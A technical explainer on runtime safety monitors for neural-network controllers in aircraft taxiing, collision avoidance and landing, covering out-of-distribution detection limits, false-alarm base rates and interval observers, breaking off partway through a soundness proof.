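In this example, an aircraft is 7 metres off the centreline, with 1 metre of uncertainty, and is heading 10 degrees outward. The edge is 10 metres from the centreline. The table gives the result for two speeds, and for the lower speed with weaker brakes.

| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Sideways drift | Furthest possible offset | Inside the edge? |
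|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 6.25 m | 1.1 m | 9.1 m | yes |
| 10 m/s | 2 m/s² | 25 m | 4.3 m | 12.3 m | no |
| 5 m/s | 1 m/s² | 12.5 m | 2.2 m | 10.2 m | no |

A check on the current position would pass the aircraft in all three cases. Doubling the speed quadruples the drift, so at 10 metres per second the aircraft leaves the runway even if the position estimate is exact. The last row might describe a wet runway, where a monitor set for dry-runway braking would pass an aircraft that may not be able to stop in time.

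Delay also reduces the margin. If the brakes take one second to respond at 5 metres per second, the aircraft drifts another 0.9 metres and could come within five centimetres of the edge. The 10 metres in this example apply to the aircraft's centre, so the engineers must already have subtracted the distance from the centre to the outer wheels.

At 10 metres per second, the alarm at 7 metres comes too late for the brakes alone. The aircraft could still have stopped inside the edge from an offset of up to about 4.7 metres, since 4.7 + 1 + 4.3 = 10. A monitor that repeats the calculation many times per second would raise the alarm at that offset, provided the aircraft drifted outward gradually and the monitor had a good estimate throughout.

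### Predicting a manoeuvre in flight

An aircraft in the air cannot brake to a halt, so its monitor has to predict some other fallback. On the F-16, Singletary and colleagues used a level turn of 180 degrees. The software simulates this turn from the current state x and computes a margin

m(x) = min{ h_b(x_T), min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of h(x_t) }.

Here x_t is the predicted state t seconds into the turn, and h measures how far that state is from the nearest limit. It is negative if the state is outside the limit. The function h_b is zero or more only if the aircraft has completed the turn by time T, when the prediction ends. Without h_b, the monitor could pass a manoeuvre that crosses a limit just after that. In the taxiing example, h would be the remaining distance to the edge, and the final condition would be that the aircraft is standing still.

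Most monitors with a fallback switch over to it completely. The F-16 software instead mixes the pilot's command u_d with the fallback command u_b:

u = (1 − λ) u_d + λ u_b, with λ = exp(−β × max{0, m(x)}).

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control, but λ rises to 1 at the limit, where the fallback has full control. The constant β sets how close the aircraft must come to a limit before the fallback has much effect.

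The pilot tried to fly through an altitude floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet and a geofence, which is the boundary of a permitted area. The aircraft stayed inside all three, including in tests that combined them. But near the floor, it bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the software, and the software started to intervene fairly far from the floor. The mathematical guarantee, however, applies to a simplified model of the aircraft, a point mass flying in still air.

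These flights do not show how well the software would work with a network, which might push against a limit for much longer than a pilot would or switch rapidly between commands. Researchers have combined networks with runtime assurance on smaller vehicles, such as the drones in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024).

### TaxiNet

The stopping-point check assumes the aircraft's position is known. In TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, a neural network estimates that position using a forward-facing camera on the right wing. From each picture, the network estimates the cross-track error (the distance left or right of the runway centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway). A conventional controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle.

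*SAVER* (2024) gives the steering rule for a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 metres per second:

steering angle = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ,

where p is the cross-track error in metres and θ the heading error in degrees. If the aircraft is 7 metres right of the centreline and points 10 degrees to the right, correct estimates give a steering angle of −9.6 degrees, which turns it left. If the network wrongly reports zero for both errors, the steering angle is zero. No check on command size would object to that, and if the estimates crept towards zero slowly, neither would a check on the rate of change. The aircraft would leave the runway about three and a half seconds later.

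Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested a neural network steering an aircraft in more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each in the X-Plane flight simulator. They chose the weather, time of day and starting position at random, with the aircraft up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off its direction. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many runs started further out, so the researchers gave the aircraft ten seconds to get there. It succeeded in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

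When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time. The controller was therefore adequate for these conditions, and the network caused the failures. It performed badly in dim early-morning light and at an intersection about 1,450 metres down the runway, where another runway interrupts the markings. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's shadow moved across the image and disrupted the network's estimates. The researchers confirmed this by switching off shadows in the simulator, which removed the afternoon fluctuations. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports that TaxiNet can also mistake other runway markings for the centreline, and describes a monitor trained on such failures.

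Retraining on more varied pictures helped a great deal. With the best version, the aircraft met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, but it still couldn't handle the intersection properly. A 0.6% rate would be far too high for an aircraft in service, although these runs included more extreme starting positions than normal taxiing would.

### The Collins Aerospace demonstration

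In 2020, Collins Aerospace demonstrated a set of monitors for this kind of network. The company says the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and was part of a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The monitors had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily, since a stationary aircraft can block a runway.

Cofer's slides describe three monitors that estimate the cross-track error without the network:

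- The GPS monitor starts from a known position and adds up the aircraft's velocity over time. This is the preferred estimate.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or if the GPS estimate has the larger error. The system also uses its estimate to reset the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations to get the velocity, and then adds up the velocity to get the position. It starts from the best GPS or vision estimate and serves when neither of the other two is available.

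A selector continually chooses the monitor with the most confident estimate.

This order is based on how fast the errors grow. A constant GPS velocity error of 5 centimetres per second causes a position error that grows in proportion to time and reaches 3 metres after a minute. A constant accelerometer error of 1 centimetre per second squared causes a position error that grows with the square of time, from half a metre after ten seconds to 18 metres after a minute. If the uncertainty u grew at this second rate, it would reach the 10 metres between the centreline and the runway edge in about 45 seconds, and the monitor would then have to stop the aircraft even if it were exactly on the centreline.

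The three monitors are not fully independent. The vision monitor relies on a view of the same runway as the network, so fog or an intersection without markings could make both fail. A wrong vision estimate could also spread to the GPS monitor through a reset, and to the inertial monitor through its starting value. A selector based on confidence would not detect this if the wrong estimate came with a small error figure.

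A second component, the contingency manager, uses the selected estimate to issue one of three commands. NORMAL leaves the network steering at the usual speed, SLOW reduces the speed, and HALT stops the aircraft. Either the current position or the predicted stopping point can trigger SLOW or HALT. SLOW shortens the stopping distance. It also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitor time to reduce its uncertainty, for example when the centreline comes back into view.

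SLOW is useful only if it comes early. In the earlier example, slowing from 10 to 5 metres per second takes almost 19 metres, and the aircraft drifts 3.3 metres sideways over that distance. If it started 7 metres from the centreline, it would cross the edge before it finished slowing.

A fourth monitor, the confidence monitor, checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. According to Cofer's slides, its purpose is to allow recovery from a temporary SLOW or HALT, rather than to stop the aircraft when the input is unfamiliar.

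This division of work is sensible. An unfamiliar picture does not stop the aircraft as long as the independent position estimate is good, which avoids many false alarms. After a HALT, the position monitors can't show whether the network would now do better, but a familiar picture is at least some evidence that it would. That evidence is weak if the network failed on a picture that resembled its training data, and the confidence monitor could then let the network resume and fail again.

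To cause failures deliberately, the team trained one network only on morning pictures and ran it at 16:00, and trained another only on afternoon pictures and ran it at noon. The slides show the morning network running without the monitors and in another run where a monitor intervenes "to maintain safety". They also show an intervention for the afternoon network, in which the predicted cross-track error triggers SLOW or HALT.

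The slides describe demonstrations and give no number of runs, largest deviation, detection delay or false-alarm rate. The demonstrations support the claim that the monitors can catch a badly trained network when the position estimates are good. They don't show how often the monitors would stop a well-trained network unnecessarily, or what happens when GPS and the network fail together. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), from the same project, claims only that the demonstration shows how several technologies "could be used to ensure safe operation".

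The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with a proof that each component meets its specification. The proofs rule out, for example, a programming mistake that issues NORMAL where the specification requires HALT, but not a wrong GPS estimate or brakes that are weaker than the specification assumes.

Boeing (2025) described tests of an automatic taxiing system on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA facility in California. Pilots on board were largely hands-off and watched the aircraft and its surroundings. Boeing does not mention an automatic monitor that would take over from the system.

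### A monitor for collision avoidance

The next system in the same DARPA programme uses a neural network to plan a detour around a second aircraft, the intruder, and back to the original route. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained the network by trial and error in a simple two-dimensional simulation. The network receives the speeds and headings of both aircraft and the distances and directions to the intruder and the goal. It uses these to produce a path of 20 waypoints, spaced 20 seconds apart, in less than 60 milliseconds.

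The network kept a safe distance and returned to the route in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. Osipychev and colleagues say the aircraft started too close together in the unresolved cases, but they still call the number of failures relatively high and say the network needs a safety layer on top. The simulations also assumed a single intruder that never changes course and whose position is known perfectly.

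Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes the monitored version, which the team demonstrated with two aircraft. A conventional backup planner works alongside the network, and each produces its own avoidance plan. The monitor then does the following:

1. It predicts the intruder's path from its reported position.
2. It predicts the test aircraft's path under each of the two plans.
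3. It assesses whether each plan keeps the required separation.
4. It selects the network's plan or the backup plan, and the aircraft flies it.

As in the stopping-point check, the monitor judges the predicted result of an action before the aircraft takes it, but here the prediction also depends on what another aircraft does. If an intruder flying at 60 metres per second turns by 10 degrees just after the prediction, it will be over 600 metres from the predicted path one minute later. In his 2020 slides, Cofer therefore stated the goal as keeping separation "given assumptions about traffic behavior".

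The monitor can respond to such changes by assessing new plans as the encounter develops. Osipychev and colleagues describe a monitor that tracks how far the aircraft has strayed from the planned path. When the accumulated error is too large, the monitor requests a new plan or switches to a backup mode.

Choosing between two plans doesn't help if both are unsafe, which may happen if the aircraft are already too close when the alert comes. An error in the intruder's reported position would also affect both planners and the monitor, because they all use that report.

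The demonstration covered ordinary encounters from various directions, a deliberately defective network, a moving storm cell and a case that required replanning. Cofer's slides do not give the separation distances or the number of times the monitor chose the backup plan. Osipychev and colleagues report a live demonstration of the network at Grant County airport in Washington State in 2021, but their 98% figure comes from simulation.

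Proof tools later found that the network did not always turn away from an approaching intruder that was exactly at the minimum distance. A network can make this mistake and still have a high success rate in random simulations, because few random encounters reach the exact boundary. A monitor that predicts separation should be able to catch the mistake in flight without identifying its cause.

### NASA's centreline monitor

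He and Schumann (2024) give a much more detailed list of checks for a taxiing network in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*. They worked at NASA's Ames Research Center with two TaxiNet-type networks and the X-Plane simulator. Their monitor reads its signals once per second and can test how long a condition has lasted. The table shows some of its checks.

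| What the monitor checks | When it objects |
|---|---|
| Size of the network's output | The cross-track or heading error is implausibly large |
| Rate of change | Either estimate jumps |
| Frozen output | Both estimates stay constant for too long while the system is active |
| Position and heading | The aircraft is near an edge and points outward for more than 10 seconds |
| Oscillation | The aircraft weaves along the runway or its steering vibrates |
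| Operating conditions | It is before 9:00 or after 14:30, or the view is too foggy |
| Camera | The picture is too dark, too bright or too blurred, or dirt blocks part of it |
| Switching | The system goes back and forth between components too often |

The monitor ignores short violations of most rules, because otherwise it would raise too many false alarms. How long it should wait before raising an alarm depends heavily on speed and heading. At 5 metres per second and 1 degree outward, an aircraft drifts 0.9 metres in ten seconds. At 10 degrees it drifts 8.7 metres, so in the earlier example it would leave the runway well before the ten seconds were up. The rule suits a slow drift and needs to be used with a stopping-point check.

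A more serious problem is that the position rule uses the network's own estimate of the cross-track error. If the network estimates 1 metre when the aircraft is 7 metres out, the rule does not detect the problem. The Collins monitors avoid this by estimating the position separately. NASA's monitor also receives navigation data such as GPS, but uses it mainly for the starting position and the speed along the runway. He and Schumann do not treat those measurements as verified either.

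The time-of-day rule is an indirect check against the training data. One of the networks was trained only on pictures from 9:00, and its success rate fell after 14:00, when the aircraft's shadow lay on the runway. Dario and colleagues call this kind of check operational design domain monitoring, because it tests whether the system is in the conditions its designers planned for. The rule needs only a clock, but it is cruder than checking the picture itself. Fremont and colleagues found that shadows were much fainter under cloud, so the rule could stop an aircraft needlessly on an overcast afternoon. The rule is also the same all year, although the sun is much lower at 14:00 in December than in June.

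Unlike the usual Simplex arrangement, NASA's design responds to an alarm by first checking whether the other network can do the job, and it switches to the trusted fallback only if neither network can. For example, the first network performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens. The second was less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor switches to it when dirt appears on one of those parts. This may avoid some unnecessary stops, but the second network is no more verified than the first, and the evidence for trusting it comes from simulated runs under similar conditions.

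He and Schumann measured how the networks' performance varied with the time of day, the starting position and the location of dirt on the lens. They used the results to set many of the monitor's thresholds. They did not report how many runway departures the finished monitor prevented or how many false alarms it raised.

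## How well does unfamiliar input predict danger?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) check makes a vehicle safer only if unfamiliar input and danger tend to occur together. They often do, but either can occur without the other.

| | Safe outcome | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A car follows another on a dry road in daylight and keeps its distance. | An aircraft taxis in ordinary light, 5 metres left of the centreline, and the network keeps estimating that it is centred. |
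| Unfamiliar input | An aircraft taxis over a tyre mark unlike any in the training pictures and stays on the centreline. | A network trained on morning pictures steers an aircraft in the afternoon. The aircraft's shadow disrupts the estimates, and it leaves the runway. |

Even a perfect OOD check would raise a false alarm at the tyre mark and miss the off-centre aircraft.

Fremont and colleagues tried something like the tyre-mark case by adding a mark to the simulated runway. They found that it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet and removed it from their tests. In Cai and Koutsoukos's test, the painted lines raised alarms even in the runs that ended without a crash.

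A wrong estimate isn't always dangerous either. If the aircraft is 5 metres right of the centreline and the network estimates 4, the controller still steers left. Many of the studies below count the network's errors because errors are easier to count than accidents, so their figures are a weaker measure of danger than they may seem.

### Why networks fail on familiar input

Training reduces the average error over the training set but can leave large errors on a few examples. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier that still mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images, and 6.3% of new images from the same collection. An OOD check has no good basis for rejecting these new images, because they are about as similar to the training data as new inputs can be.

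In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) also found frequent errors by TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. They tested it on 11,108 images that their industrial partner supplied as representative. When the aircraft was between 2.7 and 8 metres left of the centreline, the network placed it within 2.7 metres of the line 68% of the time. It made the same error 40% of the time when the aircraft was that far to the right.

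One bad frame seldom matters, because the next estimate can correct it. Errors that all point the same way for many frames are more dangerous, even if each is small. With the TaxiNet steering rule given earlier (steering angle = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ), suppose the network always places the aircraft 1 metre too far left and reads its heading as 3 degrees too far left. The aircraft stops correcting its course when the rule gives a steering angle of zero on a straight path:

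0.74 (p − 1) + 0.44 (0 − 3) = 0, so p ≈ 2.8 metres.

The aircraft therefore settles 2.8 metres right of the centreline, outside Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres. Neither error would look unusual in a single frame, and the errors would mostly cancel out if their signs varied at random.

Skid marks can have a similar effect. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, explain that a small patch may disturb TaxiNet's estimates only briefly, while a long stretch can cause a series of errors that takes the aircraft off the runway. A score computed from one frame at a time cannot distinguish a short patch from a long stretch.

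### The false-alarm arithmetic

Danger is rare in normal operation, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of the dangerous frames and flags 5% of the others. In 10,000 frames, it raises on average 0.95 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

0.95 / (0.95 + 499.95) ≈ 0.2%.

At 10 frames per second, an hour has 36,000 frames. Only about four of them are dangerous, and the detector raises about 1,800 false alarms.

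Even if the detector caught every dangerous frame, still only 0.2% of its alarms would be correct. Raising that share much requires a lower false-alarm rate, as the table shows for a detector that catches 95% of dangerous frames.

| Safe frames flagged | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 360 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 49% |

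This calculation counts individual frames, but a driver experiences episodes that span many frames. The four dangerous frames may belong to a single near miss, and 1,800 flagged frames may come from a few dozen objects that each stayed in view for several seconds. A monitor can also filter out brief false alarms by waiting for several flags in a row. Waiting doesn't help with a newly laid road surface, which can look unfamiliar for many minutes without being dangerous.

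The calculation's assumption that an OOD detector catches 95% of dangerous frames is also optimistic. If most danger arises on familiar input, a detector could catch 95% of unfamiliar frames and still miss most of the dangerous ones.

### Does an OOD check answer the right question?

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should look for the network's errors directly. They call the set of inputs on which a network f gives the right answer its model scope:

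D_f = {x : f(x) is correct}.

An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope. Two networks trained on the same data can have different scopes, so a monitor that is ideal for one may be wrong for the other. A perfect OOD check, by contrast, depends only on the training distribution.

They add that nobody can say exactly where that distribution ends. When they brightened the test images in three steps, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no obvious point at which the images fell outside the distribution.

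To test how well unfamiliar input predicts errors, researchers simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which is easy in an experiment because they know which images came from outside the familiar data. They tested it in 54 scenarios that combined familiar images with unknown kinds of object, altered images or deliberate attacks. In most scenarios, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It did best on unknown objects, where the network cannot be right, and worse on altered images and attacks. It also rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly.

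A miss rate as low as 7% depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images and on every unknown object. If half the images show unknown objects, a perfect OOD detector misses about 6% of all errors. If only one image in 100 does, it misses 86%, because most errors then occur on familiar images. A vehicle on its usual routes is probably closer to the second case.

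In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that many OOD detectors don't even measure whether an input comes from the training distribution. They trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance, computed from the classifier's features, was higher for a dog than for a familiar image only 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its training hadn't required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned features that separate them.

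In tests with 14 networks, scores based on the classifier's own uncertainty also did badly, accepting more than 60% of OOD images on average at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. Uncertainty across an ensemble can become worse at detecting OOD images as the training set grows, because the networks increasingly agree on those images too.

All these experiments used classifiers, and the problem is probably less serious for some controllers. If a network's features are the same for a wet runway and a dry one, its position estimate is the same too, and a monitor that misses the change does no harm as long as the correct estimate is also the same. But training a network only to estimate position does not require it to learn features that reveal a baggage cart on the centreline, so a score computed from its features may stay low when a cart is there.

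Li and colleagues also question whether a monitor should flag mild changes, since it is usually better for the network to handle them correctly. A popular way to improve detection is to train the network to give uncertain predictions on a collection of odd images. In their test, this training cut the network's accuracy on altered but recognisable images by over 10%.

Defenders of OOD detection can argue that it is the only warning available for conditions nobody foresaw. A monitor trained on failures needs examples of them, which nobody can collect for an unforeseen condition, while an anomaly score needs only normal data.

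This is a good reason to include an OOD check, but it doesn't show that the check works. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that engineers can measure such a detector's false-alarm rate, but not the share of all unsuitable conditions it detects, because they have no representative sample of those conditions. The detection rate of a narrower check can be easier to quantify. In the paper's example, half of the unsuitable cases arise because a car designed for Germany has left the country, and a location check detects 99% of these, or 49.5% of all unsuitable cases.

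*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether the network has extracted from the picture the meaningful features its output normally relies on. If the network's internal activity does not contain them, the monitor discards the position estimate. This is meant to catch pictures that look valid and produce a confident estimate without those features. However, a network could extract the right features and still compute the wrong position from them.

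### Three monitors for vision-based landing

Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, marked something else as a runway, or drew a box that overlapped too little with the true one. By this fairly strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

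The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the planned range for a landing. The second, an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, measured four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected images with values that were extreme for the training set. The third was a box monitor on the network's last internal layer, fitted only on detections that the network got right. Guérin and colleagues had recommended this kind of fitting after it enabled a box monitor to catch 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision.

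The table gives the results per 1,000 images. The last two columns follow from the published figures.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejections that were errors | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 159 | 22% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 41 | 150 | 21% | 19.9% |
| Box | 40 | 66 | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 24% | 17.7% |

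The OOD monitor did hardly better than chance. It caught 41 errors by rejecting 191 images in 1,000, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 39. The box monitor caught almost the same number of errors with less than half as many false alarms.

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, so Dario and colleagues emphasise that they complement each other. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images, and the error rate among the images they accepted fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The box monitor alone achieved most of this improvement while rejecting 11%.

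The researchers then altered the same test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The OOD monitor now often caught every error, but under several of these changes it did so by rejecting nearly every image. With the weakest noise, for example, the network was still right on 68% of images, but the monitor rejected almost all of them. With medium frosted blur, the monitor caught only 60 of the 386 errors per 1,000 images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 75.

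Under heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the box monitor caught fewer than 6% of those errors. A monitor that relies on the network's internal activity can fail when noise disrupts that activity, which is a reason to keep a separate check on the image.

Dario and colleagues accept the high rejection rates for altered images because such conditions are rare, but conclude that the monitors overall still reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use. Their OOD monitor was deliberately simple, and a more sophisticated one might perform better. They also judged each image separately, so the results don't show how many of the errors would have endangered a landing.

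### Failure detection for learned robot controllers

Robot researchers have an advantage here because they can often let a robot fail and record what happened. *SAFE* uses such recordings to train a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The detector learns from the network's internal features in both successful and failed runs, and outputs a single score for how likely the current run is to fail. *SAFE* reports that these features contain information about success and failure that carries over between tasks, and it tests the detector on tasks outside its training data.

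Xu and colleagues use only successful runs, because it may be difficult to collect failures that cover every scenario. Their detector compares a learned score with a threshold that changes during the task. They report that it detects failures it has never seen, but it also raised alarms on many successful runs when conditions changed. The choice between the two approaches resembles the debate about OOD detection, because examples of failure give the detector a more relevant target but cover only recorded failures.

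Base rates matter for whole runs too. FIPER raises an alarm in 72% of failed runs and 16% of successful ones. If one run in ten fails, a third of its alarms are correct. If one in 100 fails, only about 4% are. That is much higher than the 0.2% in the dangerous-frames example, mainly because that example assumed danger is far rarer.

Whether a robot finishes its task also doesn't show whether it acted safely. It may leave a towel half folded without harming anyone, or hit somebody's hand while folding the towel perfectly. Engineers who want a safety monitor therefore have to label the recordings for danger as well as for task completion.

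### Monitors learned from simulated failures

Engineers can find the conditions under which the whole vehicle fails and train a monitor to recognise them, instead of checking whether the input is unfamiliar. Torfah and colleagues did this for TaxiNet with VerifAI, an open-source toolkit that runs simulations under varied conditions and records which runs violate a requirement. Their requirement was that the aircraft come within 2.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there.

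The method has four steps:

1. The researchers described the possible conditions, including time of day, cloud, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading.
2. They ran 500 simulations with conditions drawn from this description.
3. They labelled each moment as safe if the requirement held in at least 8 of the 10 time steps that began 5 steps later. The gap gives the monitor time to warn before the aircraft strays.
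4. They trained a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the conditions, to predict the label.

The training penalized missed dangerous situations more than false alarms. The resulting monitors raised more false alarms but missed fewer cases in which the aircraft left the runway.

The first monitor received only the weather, the time and the starting position and heading. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the aircraft's shadow interfered with the network, and far fewer under heavy cloud. This improves on NASA's time-of-day rule, which doesn't account for cloud.

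The aircraft still often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The first monitor had no information about skid marks, so it could not learn this cause. The researchers trained a second monitor that also received this information for the last ten time steps. It raised an alarm after ten steps over skid marks. A simple controller that imitated a human pilot then brought the aircraft back to the centre, and the network took over again after the marks.

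Torfah and colleagues show example runs but give no false-alarm or missed-detection rates. The 500 simulations also cover the conditions thinly. Even a coarse division into 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 rain levels and 8 starting positions gives 3,072 combinations, so the decision tree has to extrapolate to most of them.

A more basic limit is that a learned monitor can recognise only causes of failure that its inputs describe. The engineers identified skid marks as a cause by watching the simulated aircraft fail. A simulator can also provide the marks' exact positions, but a real aircraft would need an up-to-date map or another camera-based detector, which could fail in the same lighting conditions as TaxiNet. Torfah and colleagues suggest keeping camera images out of the monitor's inputs for a similar reason.

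Retraining can make such a monitor out of date. When Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on more varied images, the problem with shadows disappeared. The original monitor would still hand over control on clear afternoons, even though the retrained network could handle them.

### Monitors derived from the safety requirement

Păsăreanu and colleagues work backwards from the safety requirement, so they don't need example failures. They assume that TaxiNet's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong and calculate which sequences of estimates would still keep the aircraft safe. The monitor raises an alarm when the actual sequence falls outside this set.

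The calculation uses a simplified model of the controller and the aircraft. The coarsest version of the model has three positions for the aircraft (left of the centreline, near it or right of it) and three headings (left, straight ahead or right). The controller can steer left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and point within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction.

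The researchers first check that the aircraft is safe when every estimate is correct, which rules out mistakes in the controller. They then mark every state that breaks the requirement and trace the model backwards to find the estimates that lead there. Removing those estimates leaves the largest set of estimate sequences that guarantees safety in the model.

For example, suppose the aircraft starts near the centre, pointing straight ahead, and the network wrongly estimates that it points left. The controller steers right, and in the model the aircraft is now right of the centre and pointing right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and steering right again would turn it too far. The monitor therefore accepts the next estimate only if it makes the controller steer left. The estimate "near the centre, pointing right" is wrong, but the monitor accepts it because it makes the controller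 steer left.

This monitor uses no training data and treats a wrong estimate the same way whether it comes from fog, a shadow or an ordinary picture. The coarsest version has 7 internal states. A version with 101 position bands has 301 states and took about 82 seconds to compute.

The drawback is that the monitor raises frequent alarms when the network is inaccurate. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the probability of at least one alarm approaches 1 as the aircraft keeps taxiing, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. The alarms follow from the networks' published error rates. One network reads a straight heading as pointing left 30% of the time, and from a centred start this error alone often causes a needless right turn. Following the model for two steps gives a probability of about 8% that the monitor has raised an alarm by then.

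Within the model, every one of these alarms stops an estimate that would have led to a violation, because the starting state is known and each command has exactly one result. On a real taxiway, some would be false alarms, since one steering command doesn't always carry an aircraft from the centre to more than 2.7 metres away. Missed dangers are more worrying. The monitor in effect works out the aircraft's position from its starting point and the commands since then, so a crosswind or a slippery surface could push the aircraft away from that position without setting off an alarm.

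Păsăreanu and colleagues also derive a version that uses the aircraft's actual state alongside the estimates. It permits more sequences, but it requires another sensor to measure that state, and the guarantee then depends on that sensor's maximum error.

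## How does an interval observer bound the true state?

An observer predicts the state from a model and the commands, as Păsăreanu and colleagues' monitor does, but it also corrects each prediction with a measurement. An interval observer runs two such calculations in parallel. As long as the stated assumptions hold, one stays at or below the true state and the other stays at or above it.

### The ordinary observer

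Consider a plant whose state x changes from one time step to the next according to

x' = Ax + Bu + w.

The prime marks the value at the next step. The matrix A describes how the plant moves by itself, B describes the effect of the command u, and w is a disturbance such as wind. The sensors return

y = Cx + n,

where the matrix C describes which parts of the state they measure and n is their noise.

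The Luenberger observer, which David Luenberger described in 1964, keeps an estimate x̂ of the state and updates it with

x̂' = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂).

The first two terms are the model's prediction. The bracketed term is the difference between the actual measurement and the one the estimate implies. The matrix L is the observer gain, which sets how strongly each new measurement corrects the estimate.

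As an example, take a vehicle that moves along a straight line at constant speed, with a time step of a tenth of a second. Its state consists of its position p and speed v:

p' = p + 0.1v, v' = v.

A sensor measures only the position. Suppose the gain is 1 for the position and 2.5 for the speed, and the current estimates are 10 metres and 4 metres per second. If the sensor returns 10.2 metres, the measurement exceeds the estimate by 0.2 metres. The next position estimate is 10 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 10.6 metres, and the next speed estimate is 4 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 4.5 metres per second. The observer raises the speed estimate because the vehicle is further along than expected.

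Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's shows what happens to the error e = x − x̂:

e' = (A − LC)e + w − Ln.

If repeated multiplication by A − LC shrinks every error towards zero, the effect of a bad starting estimate fades over time. In the example, without noise or disturbance, a starting speed error of 1 metre per second falls to about 0.01 after one second.

However, the observer doesn't indicate how large its error is at any moment. An estimated speed of 29.8 metres per second doesn't establish that the true speed is below a limit of 30. A Kalman filter, the usual choice in engineering, also computes the uncertainty of its estimate, but from the probabilities of different noise values. *Design of interval observers for uncertain dynamical systems*, a tutorial, describes interval observers as a deterministic counterpart to the Kalman filter. Engineers specify limits on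 the noise and disturbance instead of probabilities, and the observer computes limits on the state.

### Two copies and a soundness proof

Early work on interval observers came from biology, where models are often very uncertain. In *Interval observers for uncertain biological systems*, Gouzé, Rapaport and Hadj-Sadok (2000) computed guaranteed ranges for unmeasured quantities. Their examples were a population with three life stages and a biological water-treatment process.

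To build an interval observer, first rewrite the plant's equation so that the measurement appears in it. Since Cx = y − n,

x' = (A − LC)x + Bu + Ly + d, where d = w − Ln.

The monitor knows everything on the right except x and d. The engineers have stated limits for w and n, so it can compute the lowest and highest possible values of d, called d_lo and d_hi here. It then runs two copies of the Luenberger observer, each with the worst case added:

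x_hi' = (A − LC)x_hi + Bu + Ly + d_hi

x_lo' = (A − LC)x_lo + Bu + Ly + d_lo

The bounds are sound if the errors e_hi = x_hi − x and e_lo = x − x_lo never become negative in any component. Lan and colleagues prove this for their discrete-time observer with an argument that takes four steps:

1. At the start, the true state lies between the two bounds by assumption, so neither error is negative.
2. Subtracting the plant's equation from the observer's gives e_hi' = (A − LC)e_hi + (d_hi − d) and e_lo' = (A − LC)e_lo + (d − d_lo).
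3. The last bracket in each equation is never negative, because d lies between its limits.
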